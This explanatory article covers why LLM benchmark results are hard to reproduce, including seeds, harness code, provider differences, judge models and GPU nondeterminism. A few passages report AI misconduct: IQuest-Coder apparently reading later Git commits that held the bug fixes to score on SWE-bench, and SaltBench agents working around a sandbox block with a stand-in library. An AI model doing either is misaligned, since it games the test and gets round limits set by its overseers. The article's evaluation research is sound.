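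When parallel workers draw from one sequence of random numbers to generate problems, each number goes to whichever worker requests it first, so the problems depend on timing. Python's developers therefore expect a seed to repeat its sequence only when the program is not running multiple threads. If each worker starts its own sequence from the same seed, they all produce the same problems. Giving each problem its own seed avoids both faults.

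When a seed selects from existing files, the result also depends on those files. Saad Saoud and colleagues sorted their files by name within each household's folder and divided them into three parts. They shuffled each part with seed 42 and kept the first 5,000 files for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. To be sure of getting the same 6,000, an outsider needs the complete collection with the same folders and file names, because even one missing file could change the selection. A published list of the selected files would remove the need for the rest of the collection.

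A generator may also use a language model, for example to reword questions. The problem seed doesn't control that model's output. The model needs its own sampling seed, and not every provider accepts one. MASEval lists OpenAI's seed support as "best-effort" and Anthropic's as absent. Builders should save the model's output, because they may not be able to regenerate it.

### Remedies and their costs

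Kern advises anyone who needs exactly the same numbers to use the same version of NumPy. He writes that the standard practice is to pin the version of every piece of software involved, possibly down to the operating system. NumPy's developers spent years considering whether to keep every old version of each random function inside the library. They decided against it, partly because users would still have to specify the version they wanted. Pinning is easy at the start, but pinned software misses later corrections and may become hard to install on newer computers. Pinning also doesn't fix the problem with seeds that come from hash().

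A program can avoid problems with global state by creating its own random number generator and passing it to each function that needs one, so that unrelated code can't draw numbers from it. Van der Walt, Berg and colleagues recommend this in *SPEC 7 — Seeding Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, a proposed standard for scientific Python libraries that NumPy, SciPy and three other projects have endorsed.

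The switch can break old evaluations. Under the new interface, the same whole-number seed gives a different sequence. In libraries that make the change, code that relies only on NumPy's global seed will eventually run unseeded. Van der Walt and colleagues recommend warnings during the transition, but acknowledge that their plan does not always meet the Hinsen principle, which is that code should return the same result in the future or raise an error. Someone who ignores the warnings could run a different test without noticing.

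For seeds derived from names, Saad Saoud and colleagues recommend replacing hash() with a stable function, such as the SHA-256 that MASEval uses. The change is small, but it gives every affected instance a new seed, so the builders have to make it before they release the benchmark or give the changed benchmark a new version number.

Even with all these precautions, an outsider may not get the same problems. The builder can make this easy to check by publishing a checksum, which is a hash of the generated test set. The outsider regenerates the set, hashes it and compares the two hashes. The hashes that Gull and colleagues published to guard against swapped questions can also be used for this check once the seed is public.

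A single checksum for the whole test set can show that something differs, but identifying which problems differ requires a checksum for each one. A checksum also changes if the line endings or the order of fields change, even when every question is the same, so builders have to specify the exact file format too. If the problems themselves differ, a checksum can't recover the originals.

### Regenerating the problems or keeping the files

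The main practical objection to publishing the finished instances is their size. PyMOTW's *random*, a Python tutorial, points out that saving random values may not be practical for large amounts of data, while a seed takes almost no space. In the home battery benchmark, each image takes 98,304 bytes before compression, so a separate image for every instance would need about 650 gigabytes.

But evaluators rarely use everything a generator can produce. The images for the 500 test instances would take up only about 49 megabytes. When Saad Saoud and colleagues released their paper, neither the source code nor the full set of instances was public, so outsiders could not regenerate or download the test.

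An outsider who has only the finished files can't tell whether the builders dropped problems that gave unwelcome results, and can't generate new problems for a rerun with a fresh seed. With the generator and the original seed, an outsider can check that the published problems are the ones the procedure selects.

If a test is small enough to store, builders should publish both the files and the generator, as Gazak and colleagues did with Sophon. If a later run of the generator produces different questions, outsiders should repeat the original evaluation with the files, which contain the questions the models received. If a test is too large to store in full, builders can publish the instances they used, along with a seed and checksum for each of the others.

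## What publishing the harness code fixes and what it leaves open

Two teams can use identical test problems and still report different scores, because their harnesses may word the prompts or mark the answers differently. When evaluators publish their harness and name a commit hash, outsiders can read those choices in the code instead of guessing them from a paper. But the hash does not show that the evaluators ran that code, and many things that affect a score are not in the repository.

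### How Git computes a commit hash

Git, the most widely used version-control system, starts by hashing each file it tracks. If a file contains only the line "version 1", Git adds a short header with the length in bytes ("blob 10") and hashes the result with SHA-1, which gives 83baae61804e65cc73a7201a7252750c76066a30. Changing the line to "version 2" changes the hash to 1f7a7a472abf3dd9643fd615f6da379c4acb3e3a.

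Git then lists the name, type and hash of everything in each folder, and hashes that list too. A folder's list includes the hashes of its subfolders, so the hash of the top folder depends on every tracked file. The commit itself is a short text with the top folder's hash, the previous commit's hash, the names of the people who wrote and saved the change, two dates and a message. Git hashes this text to get the commit hash:

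hₙ = H(tₙ, hₙ₋₁, mₙ)

Here hₙ is the hash of the nth commit, tₙ the hash of the top folder and mₙ the names, dates and message. If someone changes one character of a prompt, tₙ changes, and so do hₙ and the hash of every later commit. Nobody can alter an old version and keep its hash without breaking SHA-1. Researchers constructed two files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, and Git now checks for that kind of attack.

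Papers often print only the first seven of a commit hash's 40 digits. Seven digits allow about 268 million values, which is enough to find a commit in a repository. But someone could make an altered commit with the same first seven digits by trying small variations of its message. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), which compares tools that look for security flaws in code, avoids this by printing all 40 digits for the two harness commits behind its main results.

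### What the hash doesn't prove

Citing a commit hash in a paper does not show that the code at that commit produced the paper's numbers. Evaluators can run one version, clean it up afterward and cite the cleaned-up version. The harness can reduce this risk by writing the hash into the results file when a run starts, but outsiders still have to trust that nobody edited the file.

The hash doesn't prove when someone wrote the code either. The dates in a commit normally come from the committer's computer clock, and Git lets users set them to anything. The order of commits is more reliable, because a commit that contains another's hash must have come later.

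*Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) uses a similar chain so outsiders can check that the researchers fixed their analysis before they had the data. Its manifest lists the path, size and SHA-256 hash of every file that affects a verdict, along with the library versions, the commit and whether there were uncommitted edits. Each new manifest names the one it replaces. But the owner of such a chain could rebuild it all after seeing the data, so the dates are convincing only if someone outside the project received a copy or a hash at the time.

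The code may also disappear. The owner of a repository can delete it, make it private or rewrite its history, and hosting services close, as Google's did in 2016. An archive with permanent identifiers is safer. Zenodo, which the physics laboratory CERN runs, gives each deposit a digital object identifier (DOI), which still leads to the deposit if its web address changes. A new version of the files gets a new DOI. Zenodo can archive a release from GitHub automatically, but it saves the files without their Git history, so a reader can't recompute the commit hash from the deposit alone. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, also keeps the history, and its identifiers for commits contain the Git hashes.

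### What the code settles

The harness code contains the prompt's wording, any worked examples before the question, and the limit on output tokens. It also determines how often the harness retries a failed request, and whether a question whose requests keep failing is counted as wrong or excluded from the score. After the model replies, the code extracts an answer and applies a scoring rule.

Suppose a model gets the pencil problem whose correct answer is 79 and replies, "Answer: 79. I left out the 9 broken ones." A harness that takes the number after "Answer:" gets 79 and marks the reply right, while one that takes the last number gets 9 and marks it wrong. If another model replies "8 × 11 − 9 = 79", the first harness marks it wrong because there is no "Answer:", and the second marks it right. Neither rule is always stricter, and which models each one favours depends on how they phrase their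 answers. If a paper's only description of the rule is "we extracted the final answer", it could mean either one.

The research organisation Epoch AI compared four popular libraries in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. All four can run GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The test's creators released code for it, but evaluators usually rewrite the test for their own library. The questions and answers stay the same, while the prompts and default settings differ:

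| Library | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | "Let's think step by step" after the choices | None | 0.0 for models behind an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then end with a line in the form "Answer: B" | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 from the command line |
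| Groq's openbench | End with a line in the form "Answer: B" | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

(An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a hosted model. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.)

When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, average GPQA scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 of the test's 198 questions. The gap was not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test with one implementation. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the range as an effect of configuration and left out both facts. In a separate comparison, developers' GPQA scores did not differ significantly from Epoch AI's for any of the top models it checked. A test with 198 questions could miss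 a difference of a few points, but these results give no sign that prompt wording distorts GPQA scores for current reasoning models.

Prompts can matter much more for other models, such as the older GPT-NeoX-20B, which had a 46-point gap on ARC-Easy. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an effect that is small for one model and test will be small for others.

The scaffold has a larger effect. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 real software bugs, and the scaffold gives it the tools to read files, edit them and run programs. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The Decoder describes a chart in which the two models' scores with three scaffolds range from about 55% to 72%. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from its score on this benchmark unless the evaluators also identify the scaffold.

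Epoch AI describes a trade-off in choosing a scaffold. A small standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, and outsiders can rerun it. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators need a leading product such as Claude Code, but its results are harder to reproduce. They could also adapt the scaffold to each model, but they risk tuning it to the test.

The code at a given commit contains only the default settings, which an evaluator can override when starting a run. For example, they might run gpt-oss's script at temperature 0.5 instead of the default 1.0 without changing any file. The run record therefore needs to include the full command and the settings the harness used.

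### Sharing one harness

Teams that share a harness don't have to rewrite each test from a description. The best-known example is the Language Model Evaluation Harness from the non-profit group EleutherAI, which Biderman and colleagues presented in a 2024 paper. Since version 0.4, most of its tasks have been short configuration files that specify the dataset, the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the extraction pattern and the metric.

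Each task also has a version number, which the harness prints next to the score. The maintainers are supposed to raise the number when they change a task in a way that affects scores, so a reader who sees version 2 in one paper and version 3 in another knows not to compare the scores directly. For the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the harness scores the same replies under two extraction rules, one that accepts only a number in the dataset's own answer format and one that takes the last number in the reply, and reports both scores.

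Tasks share code that formats chats and sends requests, and a change to that code can affect scores without changing any task's version number. Epoch AI also notes that the harness has several GPQA templates, depending on the evaluation and the type of model. A reader therefore needs the full task name, its version, and the release or commit of the harness. Two teams that use the same harness also share its bugs.

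Epoch AI builds its own evaluations on Inspect, another shared framework. Epoch's documentation says that the task definitions it publishes are "extremely close" to the code it ran, and that it plans to pin each run to an exact Git revision. A close copy is enough for most purposes, but someone trying to explain a two-point difference in scores can't rule out the remaining differences in the code as the cause.

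In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how often users have trouble with harnesses. They collected 19,638 issues (bug reports, feature requests and questions) from the GitHub pages of 57 harnesses. They then used language models, calibrated against human labels, to sort 16,560 of the issues by cause and by stage of the evaluation.

The largest share of the issues, 41.4%, concerned the stage at which a harness connects to models, datasets and judges. Of the issues with preparing a model, 48.5% were problems with remote APIs, such as failed logins, changed addresses and rate limits. Of the issues with preparing the input, 76.4% involved loading benchmark data. The most common causes overall were missing features (24.3%), gaps in the documentation (20.3%) and failure to check inputs (17.2%). Scoring errors made up 8.3%.

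These are shares of what users reported, so they don't show how often an evaluation goes wrong. They probably understate scoring errors, because users notice a crash and may report it, but a harness that marks 3% of correct answers wrong only lowers the score slightly. Few harnesses help users notice such a change. Only 13 of the 57 estimate the uncertainty of a score, and five warn users when a score drops between runs. The sample also consists of active projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, so it is weak evidence about the scripts that researchers write for a single paper.

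### Edits that nobody committed

Evaluators often fix a prompt or a parser and start the next run without committing the change. Git still gives the hash of the last commit, so the record points to code that differs from the code that ran.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a study of guardrails, which are filters that screen requests to a model. Its harness recorded the commit, decoding settings, judge model, benchmark and range of prompts for every set of results, but it also recorded each time that the code had uncommitted edits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the commit therefore identifies only the starting point, and direct readers to the code archive they released.

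Some groups of runs list several commits. Zhang and colleagues say that these differ only in analysis or configuration code, not in the code that produced the responses. An outsider can't confirm this from the commits, because the uncommitted edits could have been in any part of the code. But the release also includes the judgment on every response, so anyone can recompute the published numbers. The uncertainty about the code mainly affects someone who wants to collect new responses with exactly the same code.

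The simplest remedy is for the harness to block official runs while there are uncommitted edits. *SaltBench* has a narrower check. Its script stops if the hashes of the problem files or the checker differ from the pinned ones.

The harness can also save the edits with each run, so that anyone with the commit and the saved changes can reconstruct the edited files. But Git's standard diff leaves out new files that haven't been added to the repository, so the harness has to save those separately.

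*Actions with Receipts* (2026), which proposes records for auditing AI agents that use tools, adds a check after the run. A program confirms that every file in the manifest exists, matches its hash and belongs to the same run. The check can catch a missing file or an accidental swap, but not a value that was wrong when the harness recorded it.

### Tools, libraries and containers

A harness often starts other programs, and its commit hash doesn't identify their versions. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* covers 180 runs of four security tools, and the evidence for each tool's version varies. Every run record for Codex Security and DeepSec includes the version. The run records for Claude Code don't, but the researchers checked the version before the runs and in the installed program. For Snyk Code, the archive of the main runs doesn't include the version. The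 researchers assume that the computer still had a version published before the runs and that nobody upgraded it in between.

*SaltBench* has a similar gap. Its author, Jason Hickey, ran Claude Code, which updates often. The usual command starts the newest version, so two runs a week apart could use different software even if the harness hadn't changed. Hickey avoided this by giving the full path to one version, which was two releases behind the newest.

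However, the results don't record which build ran. Hickey had to work it out afterward, and his evidence that two stages of the study used the same program is that the file had the same size in bytes. This is weak evidence, because two builds can have the same size but different contents. If the harness had recorded a hash of the program file at the start of each run, comparing the hashes would have shown whether the two stages used the same build.

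Code libraries raise the same problem, and there are more of them. The guardrail study specifies a version range for each library, which might be "2.0 or later", so someone who installs them next year may get newer versions than the study used. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries need.

A newer version of a verification tool can make correct answers look wrong. For one part of *SaltBench*, Hickey checked 15 reference proofs with Verus, a program that verifies code. The version that came with the benchmark accepted all 15, but the current release rejected five. An evaluator who had installed the latest version could have blamed the model for such failures.

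A container image packages the harness with its libraries and most of the operating system, so evaluators don't have to install each part. Each image has a tag, such as "latest", and a digest, which is a hash of its contents. The owner can move a tag to a new image, but a digest always refers to the same one. Hickey pins the images for SWE-bench Verified by digest.

Publishing only the recipe for a container image is less reliable than publishing the image itself, because a recipe that installs "the current version" of a package will install a different version once the package is updated. Even a pinned image can disappear from the server that hosts it, so the image needs to be archived along with the code. The image also doesn't include the graphics hardware, which can slightly change a model's output.

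An exact copy of an image preserves its mistakes. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench, but according to The Decoder, the test environment contained each project's full Git history, and the model looked up the later commits that fixed the bugs. Anyone who reran the evaluation with the same image would also have given the model access to those fixes.

Faulty environments can also change the task. In one set of *SaltBench* runs, the sandbox, which restricts the files a program can use, blocked a folder the agents needed to build their code. Some builds failed. Other agents worked around this, in one case with a 61-byte stand-in for the missing library, and some of these runs passed. Hickey discarded the whole set, including a condition that had passed all three runs, because the agents had put their effort into repairing the environment. He then reran the set with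 the sandbox fixed.

Evaluators may also leave out problems they can't get to run. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties. If the other 23 had counted as failures, a score of 70% would have been 66.8%. An outsider trying to reproduce a score therefore needs the list of problems that ran as well as the container image.

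### Live websites

A container can't preserve the live web, so if a model is allowed to search during a test, its results depend on what sites contain that day. A page that explains the answer may appear after the first evaluation, and Epoch AI warns that an agent may even find the original dataset. Evaluators can block known sites, but they have to keep extending the blocklist, and anyone who reruns the test needs the version used in the original evaluation.

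Anyone reproducing an evaluation also has to know whether the model searched the web. *SaltBench*'s main log for its runs with Gemini models listed each search but not the result, so Hickey couldn't tell whether the software had answered or refused the request. He later found a fuller record, which showed that three of the 272 Gemini runs in the main comparison had received search results. The harness code alone would not have revealed those runs. He kept their scores but excluded the runs from comparisons.

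If a test doesn't need current information, evaluators can use saved copies of web pages. This gives every model the same material, but the test no longer measures how well a model can use the live web. For a live test, the harness can save each page the model received, which lets outsiders see those pages but not repeat the search.

### Models that change behind a name

A harness usually identifies a model by name. For open-weight models, the name often refers to a repository on the Hugging Face Hub, where most developers publish their weights. The repository has a commit history, and unless the code specifies a revision, it downloads the latest one. The developer may have changed the weights, the chat template or the settings since the original evaluation.

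Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied whether simple classifiers can read the truth from a model's internal activations when the model lies. He acknowledges that he did not pin the model revisions or most library versions, so reusing his random seeds doesn't guarantee the same numbers. Some saved results lack the code version. He also stored several trained variants in a shared location, so the recorded path doesn't prove which weights were there at the time.

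Outsiders can redraw Jayabahu's figures from the summary data he published, but they can't confirm that a new run uses the same models. He could have prevented much of this by adding a revision hash to each download and saving each variant under its own name.

Many evaluators send requests for an open-weight model to a hosting provider instead of running the weights themselves. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond through many providers, averaging four runs for each, and found that every model's score varied with the provider. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through Together and Fireworks but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud.

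Such gaps don't mean that some providers had a less capable model. Epoch AI found several technical causes:

- Some providers rejected requests because there were too many.
- Some returned empty replies or cut them off early.
- Some had a lower token limit than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, so Epoch AI dropped the providers that could not supply them.
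- One provider did not receive the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

The harness also affected the size of the gaps. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times, then counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its public results, it normally keeps retrying until no errors remain. Under that usual rule, a provider that rejected many requests would have scored higher, although one that cut replies short might not have. Outsiders can read the retry rule in the code, but they need the error records to separate failed requests from wrong answers.

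The route to a provider can also affect scores. Fireworks was among the high scorers for GLM-4.6 when Epoch AI sent requests to it directly, but requests sent through the intermediary OpenRouter ran into rate limits and faulty replies. Scores can also differ between interfaces to the developer's own service. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one.

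The programmer Simon Willison suggested in 2025 that providers should have a shared set of test cases to check that they run a model correctly. He points out that this is harder because models don't always give the same answer, even at temperature 0. Such a test would have to compare scores over many questions, though a few requests could catch a missing setting or a low token limit.

Evaluators of closed models can't pin the weights. *Actions with Receipts* recommends recording the provider's version name and the date of the requests, without claiming that these identify the exact weights. The date doesn't let anyone retrieve the old model, but it can help explain a changed score if the provider announced an update between runs.

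### Judges that change

The same problems apply to judge models. Benchmarks such as SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, use a judge model to grade the answers, and tau-bench uses a second model to play the customer. The harness code fixes the judge's name and instructions. If the provider changes or withdraws the judge, the same answers may get a different score even though the code and the tested model are unchanged.

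The guardrail study shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The researchers first used GPT-5 nano to judge whether responses were harmful, then used GPT-5 mini to judge the same stored responses. For one model and type of attack, the share judged harmful fell from 83% to 68%. Repeating the judgments with GPT-5 mini changed the refusal counts by no more than one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point drop.

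A panel of four judges from several companies differed even more on some responses, with the highest rates two to four times the lowest. Much of the disagreement was over responses that outlined an attack but left out the harmful details. All four judges found significantly fewer harmful responses in the same one of two conditions. A comparison within one study can therefore hold when the judge changes, but it isn't safe to compare absolute rates from studies that used different judges.

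The researchers stored a hash of the judge's configuration with their results. The hash would change if someone edited an instruction or used a different model name, but not if the provider changed the model behind that name. Evaluators can avoid such changes by running an open-weight judge themselves at a fixed revision. If they need a hosted judge, they can keep a set of answers that people have already marked and have the judge grade it again before each new evaluation. If the judge's marks have shifted by more than they normally vary, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

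## Why the same prompt can get a different answer

A model may give different answers even when an evaluator regenerates the same problems, runs the same harness code and sends the same prompts. The software normally picks each token at random, and a sampling seed controls this randomness. The server's workload can also slightly change the results of the model's arithmetic, and the seed does not control those changes. The provider may also have changed or replaced the model.

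Evaluators should first check that the prompts are identical. Llama 3.2's chat template puts the date in the prompt, so a run that continues past midnight sends different text. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared outputs from different types of graphics processor (GPU). When their runs spanned two days, the change of date caused mismatched outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts. These mismatches looked like a hardware effect, so they fixed the date for all the experiments they reported.

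### Temperature and the sampling seed

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ its probability and T the temperature. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, they would have these probabilities:

| Temperature | Token A (score 2) | Token B (score 1) | Token C (score 0) |
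|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1 from a sequence that the sampling seed determines. A draw of 0.7 gives token B at temperature 1, because it is above 0.665, but token A at temperature 0.5. The same seed can therefore give different text at different temperatures. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), so the seed has no effect.

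*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a fixed seed is enough to repeat an output only if the weights, full input, decoding method and numerical environment also stay the same. Suppose a rounding difference lowers token A's probability at temperature 1 from 0.6652 to 0.6650. A random draw of 0.6651 would then select token B instead of A.

A server that handles many requests at once also has to keep their random draws separate. Otherwise, one request can use a random number that another would have used. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has a mode that avoids this by computing random noise for each request from that request's seed. It adds the noise to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total, which gives each token the same chance as it would have in an ordinary draw.

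Setting a seed does not always make outputs repeatable. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, a setting that limits the draw to the likeliest tokens. The outputs stayed the same when every request used ordinary sampling.

### How server load changes the arithmetic

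Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, each 1,004 rounds back to 1,000, and the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 and 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

Language models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers together first gives a total of about 1.0078, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same result.

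To use a GPU efficiently, a server processes several requests together in a batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. With one request, the GPU may split its four numbers between two processors, which each add a pair. In the three-digit example, this gives 1,010. With four requests, the GPU can keep both processors busy by giving each one whole requests. Each processor then adds a request's numbers from left to right, which gives 1,000 whatever the other requests contain.

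*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the same prompt can get different answers mainly because a server's outputs depend on what other users send, which no single user can control. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same outputs. The same problem occurs on other kinds of processor besides GPUs. The post quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example of a more common explanation, that a GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. But the calculations that a language model uses to generate text normally don't depend on which processor finishes first. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

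Servers also save work between requests, which can change the order of addition. If several prompts begin with the same text, the server may process that text once and reuse the result. Benchmark prompts often share instructions or worked examples, so the output for one problem can depend on whether the server has already processed another. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that Llama-3.1-8B gave to possible next tokens with and without this reuse. With the standard settings of vLLM, another open-source server program, only three of 14 pairs matched exactly.

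### How one token changes the rest of an answer

In greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the text only if the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the texts diverged there.

Cooper and colleagues checked 2.6 million token positions in models' answers for near-ties. At about 1% of the positions, the leading token was at most 1.1 times as likely as the runner-up. Switching to another type of GPU typically changed the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities by about 6%.

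If each token has a probability p of changing, the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

The measurements by Cooper and colleagues imply that p is roughly 0.3% when the GPU type changes. At that rate, the chance of divergence is 45% for a 200-token answer and 99.8% for a 2,000-token answer. These figures are probably somewhat high, because their predictions from this formula were typically 1.5 times the divergence they observed. Longer answers are still more likely to diverge, so reasoning models, which write long answers, are especially prone to it.

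Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) give this in *LLM-42* as the main reason that whole answers differ, because any single token usually stays the same. They sent 350 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again at six per second so that the server would batch them. The two answers to a prompt typically began with hundreds of identical tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

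Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on repeated requests. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city.

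The company then replaced the server's kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation, with batch-invariant ones. These add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size, so a request gets the same output no matter which other requests are in its batch. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### How much scores change

A different text often leads to the same final answer. Xin and colleagues gave two models the 1,319 problems in GSM8K at temperature 0, with eight problems at a time, 64 at a time and all of them at once:

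| Model | Problems with different text | Problems with a different final answer | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.71% to 94.01% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.62% to 94.92% |

The scores moved by only 0.3 points, or about four problems, because some answers improved while others got worse. A reader who cares only about the overall score could ignore these changes, but someone comparing individual answers before and after a change to the prompt would need to account for them.

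The effect can be much larger on AIME, a mathematics competition whose 2024 benchmark has 30 problems. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation of the 12 AIME scores was 9.15 percentage points. Papers on this subject often cite this result as showing that system settings can change AIME accuracy by up to 9%.

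For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst scores must be at least 17.5 points apart. Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points, so the best and worst settings must have differed by at least six problems.

This was the most extreme case. The other three models had standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.6 points on AIME. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was at most 1.6 points for every model. The experiment also changed the hardware, so server load alone doesn't account for the 9%. When Yuan and colleagues used FP32 instead of BF16, the variation on AIME disappeared for all four models.

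### Changes of hardware

Large models often run on several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of a layer's weights, and for some layers the GPUs have to add their partial results. The number of GPUs can therefore change the order of addition. In the three-digit example, one GPU working from left to right would get 1,000, while two GPUs that each added a pair would get 1,010.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by itself in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. They ran Qwen3-8B on AIME with one, two, four and eight GPUs, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of more than 4%. They then tried 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, using fixed sampling seeds. The standard software gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem, so no two combinations matched. Batch-invariant kernels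 reduced the average to 7.87. When they also fixed the order of addition across GPUs, every combination gave the same output, but the model took 22% to 63% longer than with the standard software.

The type of GPU can also change the answer, because server software chooses different kernels for different types and some types round differently. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four tests using three types of GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. Even at temperature 0, the output text differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of the problems in each test.

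More precise arithmetic makes such changes rare. Running a model entirely in FP32 doubles the memory and time it needs, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores most weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast reduced the share of problems where the text differed to 0.51% or less. It can't guarantee identical text, because making arithmetic ten times more precise only makes changed tokens about ten times rarer.

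Cooper and colleagues therefore also fixed the order of addition in the layers that do most of the calculation. Their system, ReproFuse, was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. In all their tests, only one problem still produced different text. A calculation outside those layers caused the difference, and the final answer was the same.

### Remedies for server load and their costs

Batch-invariant kernels are the most direct remedy, but they don't switch to the fastest method for each batch size. SGLang and vLLM offer modes based on them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* introduced SGLang's deterministic mode in September 2025. Later systems are designed to recover the lost speed.

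LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with the standard kernels and then checks them in groups of a fixed size, so the check always adds numbers in the same order. If the check produces a different token, LLM-42 keeps the text before that point, uses the token from the check and generates the rest again. Only requests that need repeatable output go through the check, so others on the same server can run at nearly full speed.

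CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant because most standard kernels process a request the same way at any position in a batch of a given size. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches padded with dummy entries to a fixed size, such as 256. This padding wastes little when the server is busy, but with only one real request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode at batch sizes above 64.

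Detent, by Xin and colleagues, keeps many of the fast kernels. Some of these are already batch-invariant, but the server chooses among them according to the batch, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. Detent identifies which of these choices depend on the batch and fixes as few of them as possible. It then takes about 10 to 20 minutes to find fast settings for the expected workload. Those settings may be slow if the workload changes. In the worst test, processing long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings meant for short chats as with settings tuned for long documents.

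The published costs come from different tests:

| Method | Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU | 42 seconds, against 26 for standard vLLM |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | LMSYS | 256 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU | 34% slower on average |
| LLM-42 | Gond and colleagues | 11 requests, one of which needed a repeatable output | 911 tokens per second, against 931 for standard SGLang and 415 for its deterministic mode |
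| CoRun | Zhao and colleagues | Three large models on several workloads | 15% to 324% more output per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | Models with 30 and 70 billion parameters on four GPUs | 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for SGLang's and vLLM's own modes |

The largest figures in the last row overstate the usual slowdown, because some come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Xin and colleagues also tested each system at loads it could handle. In the two comparisons they report, the existing modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

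Detent's developers also compared it with their own adaptation of LLM-42. When every request needed a repeatable output, LLM-42 took 3.9 to 5.1 times as long as Detent. When only 2% of requests did, LLM-42 took 1.15 to 1.20 times as long, even though Detent still made every output repeatable. These are the developers' own tests of a system published in November 2026, but they checked that their adaptation performed about as well as the original LLM-42.

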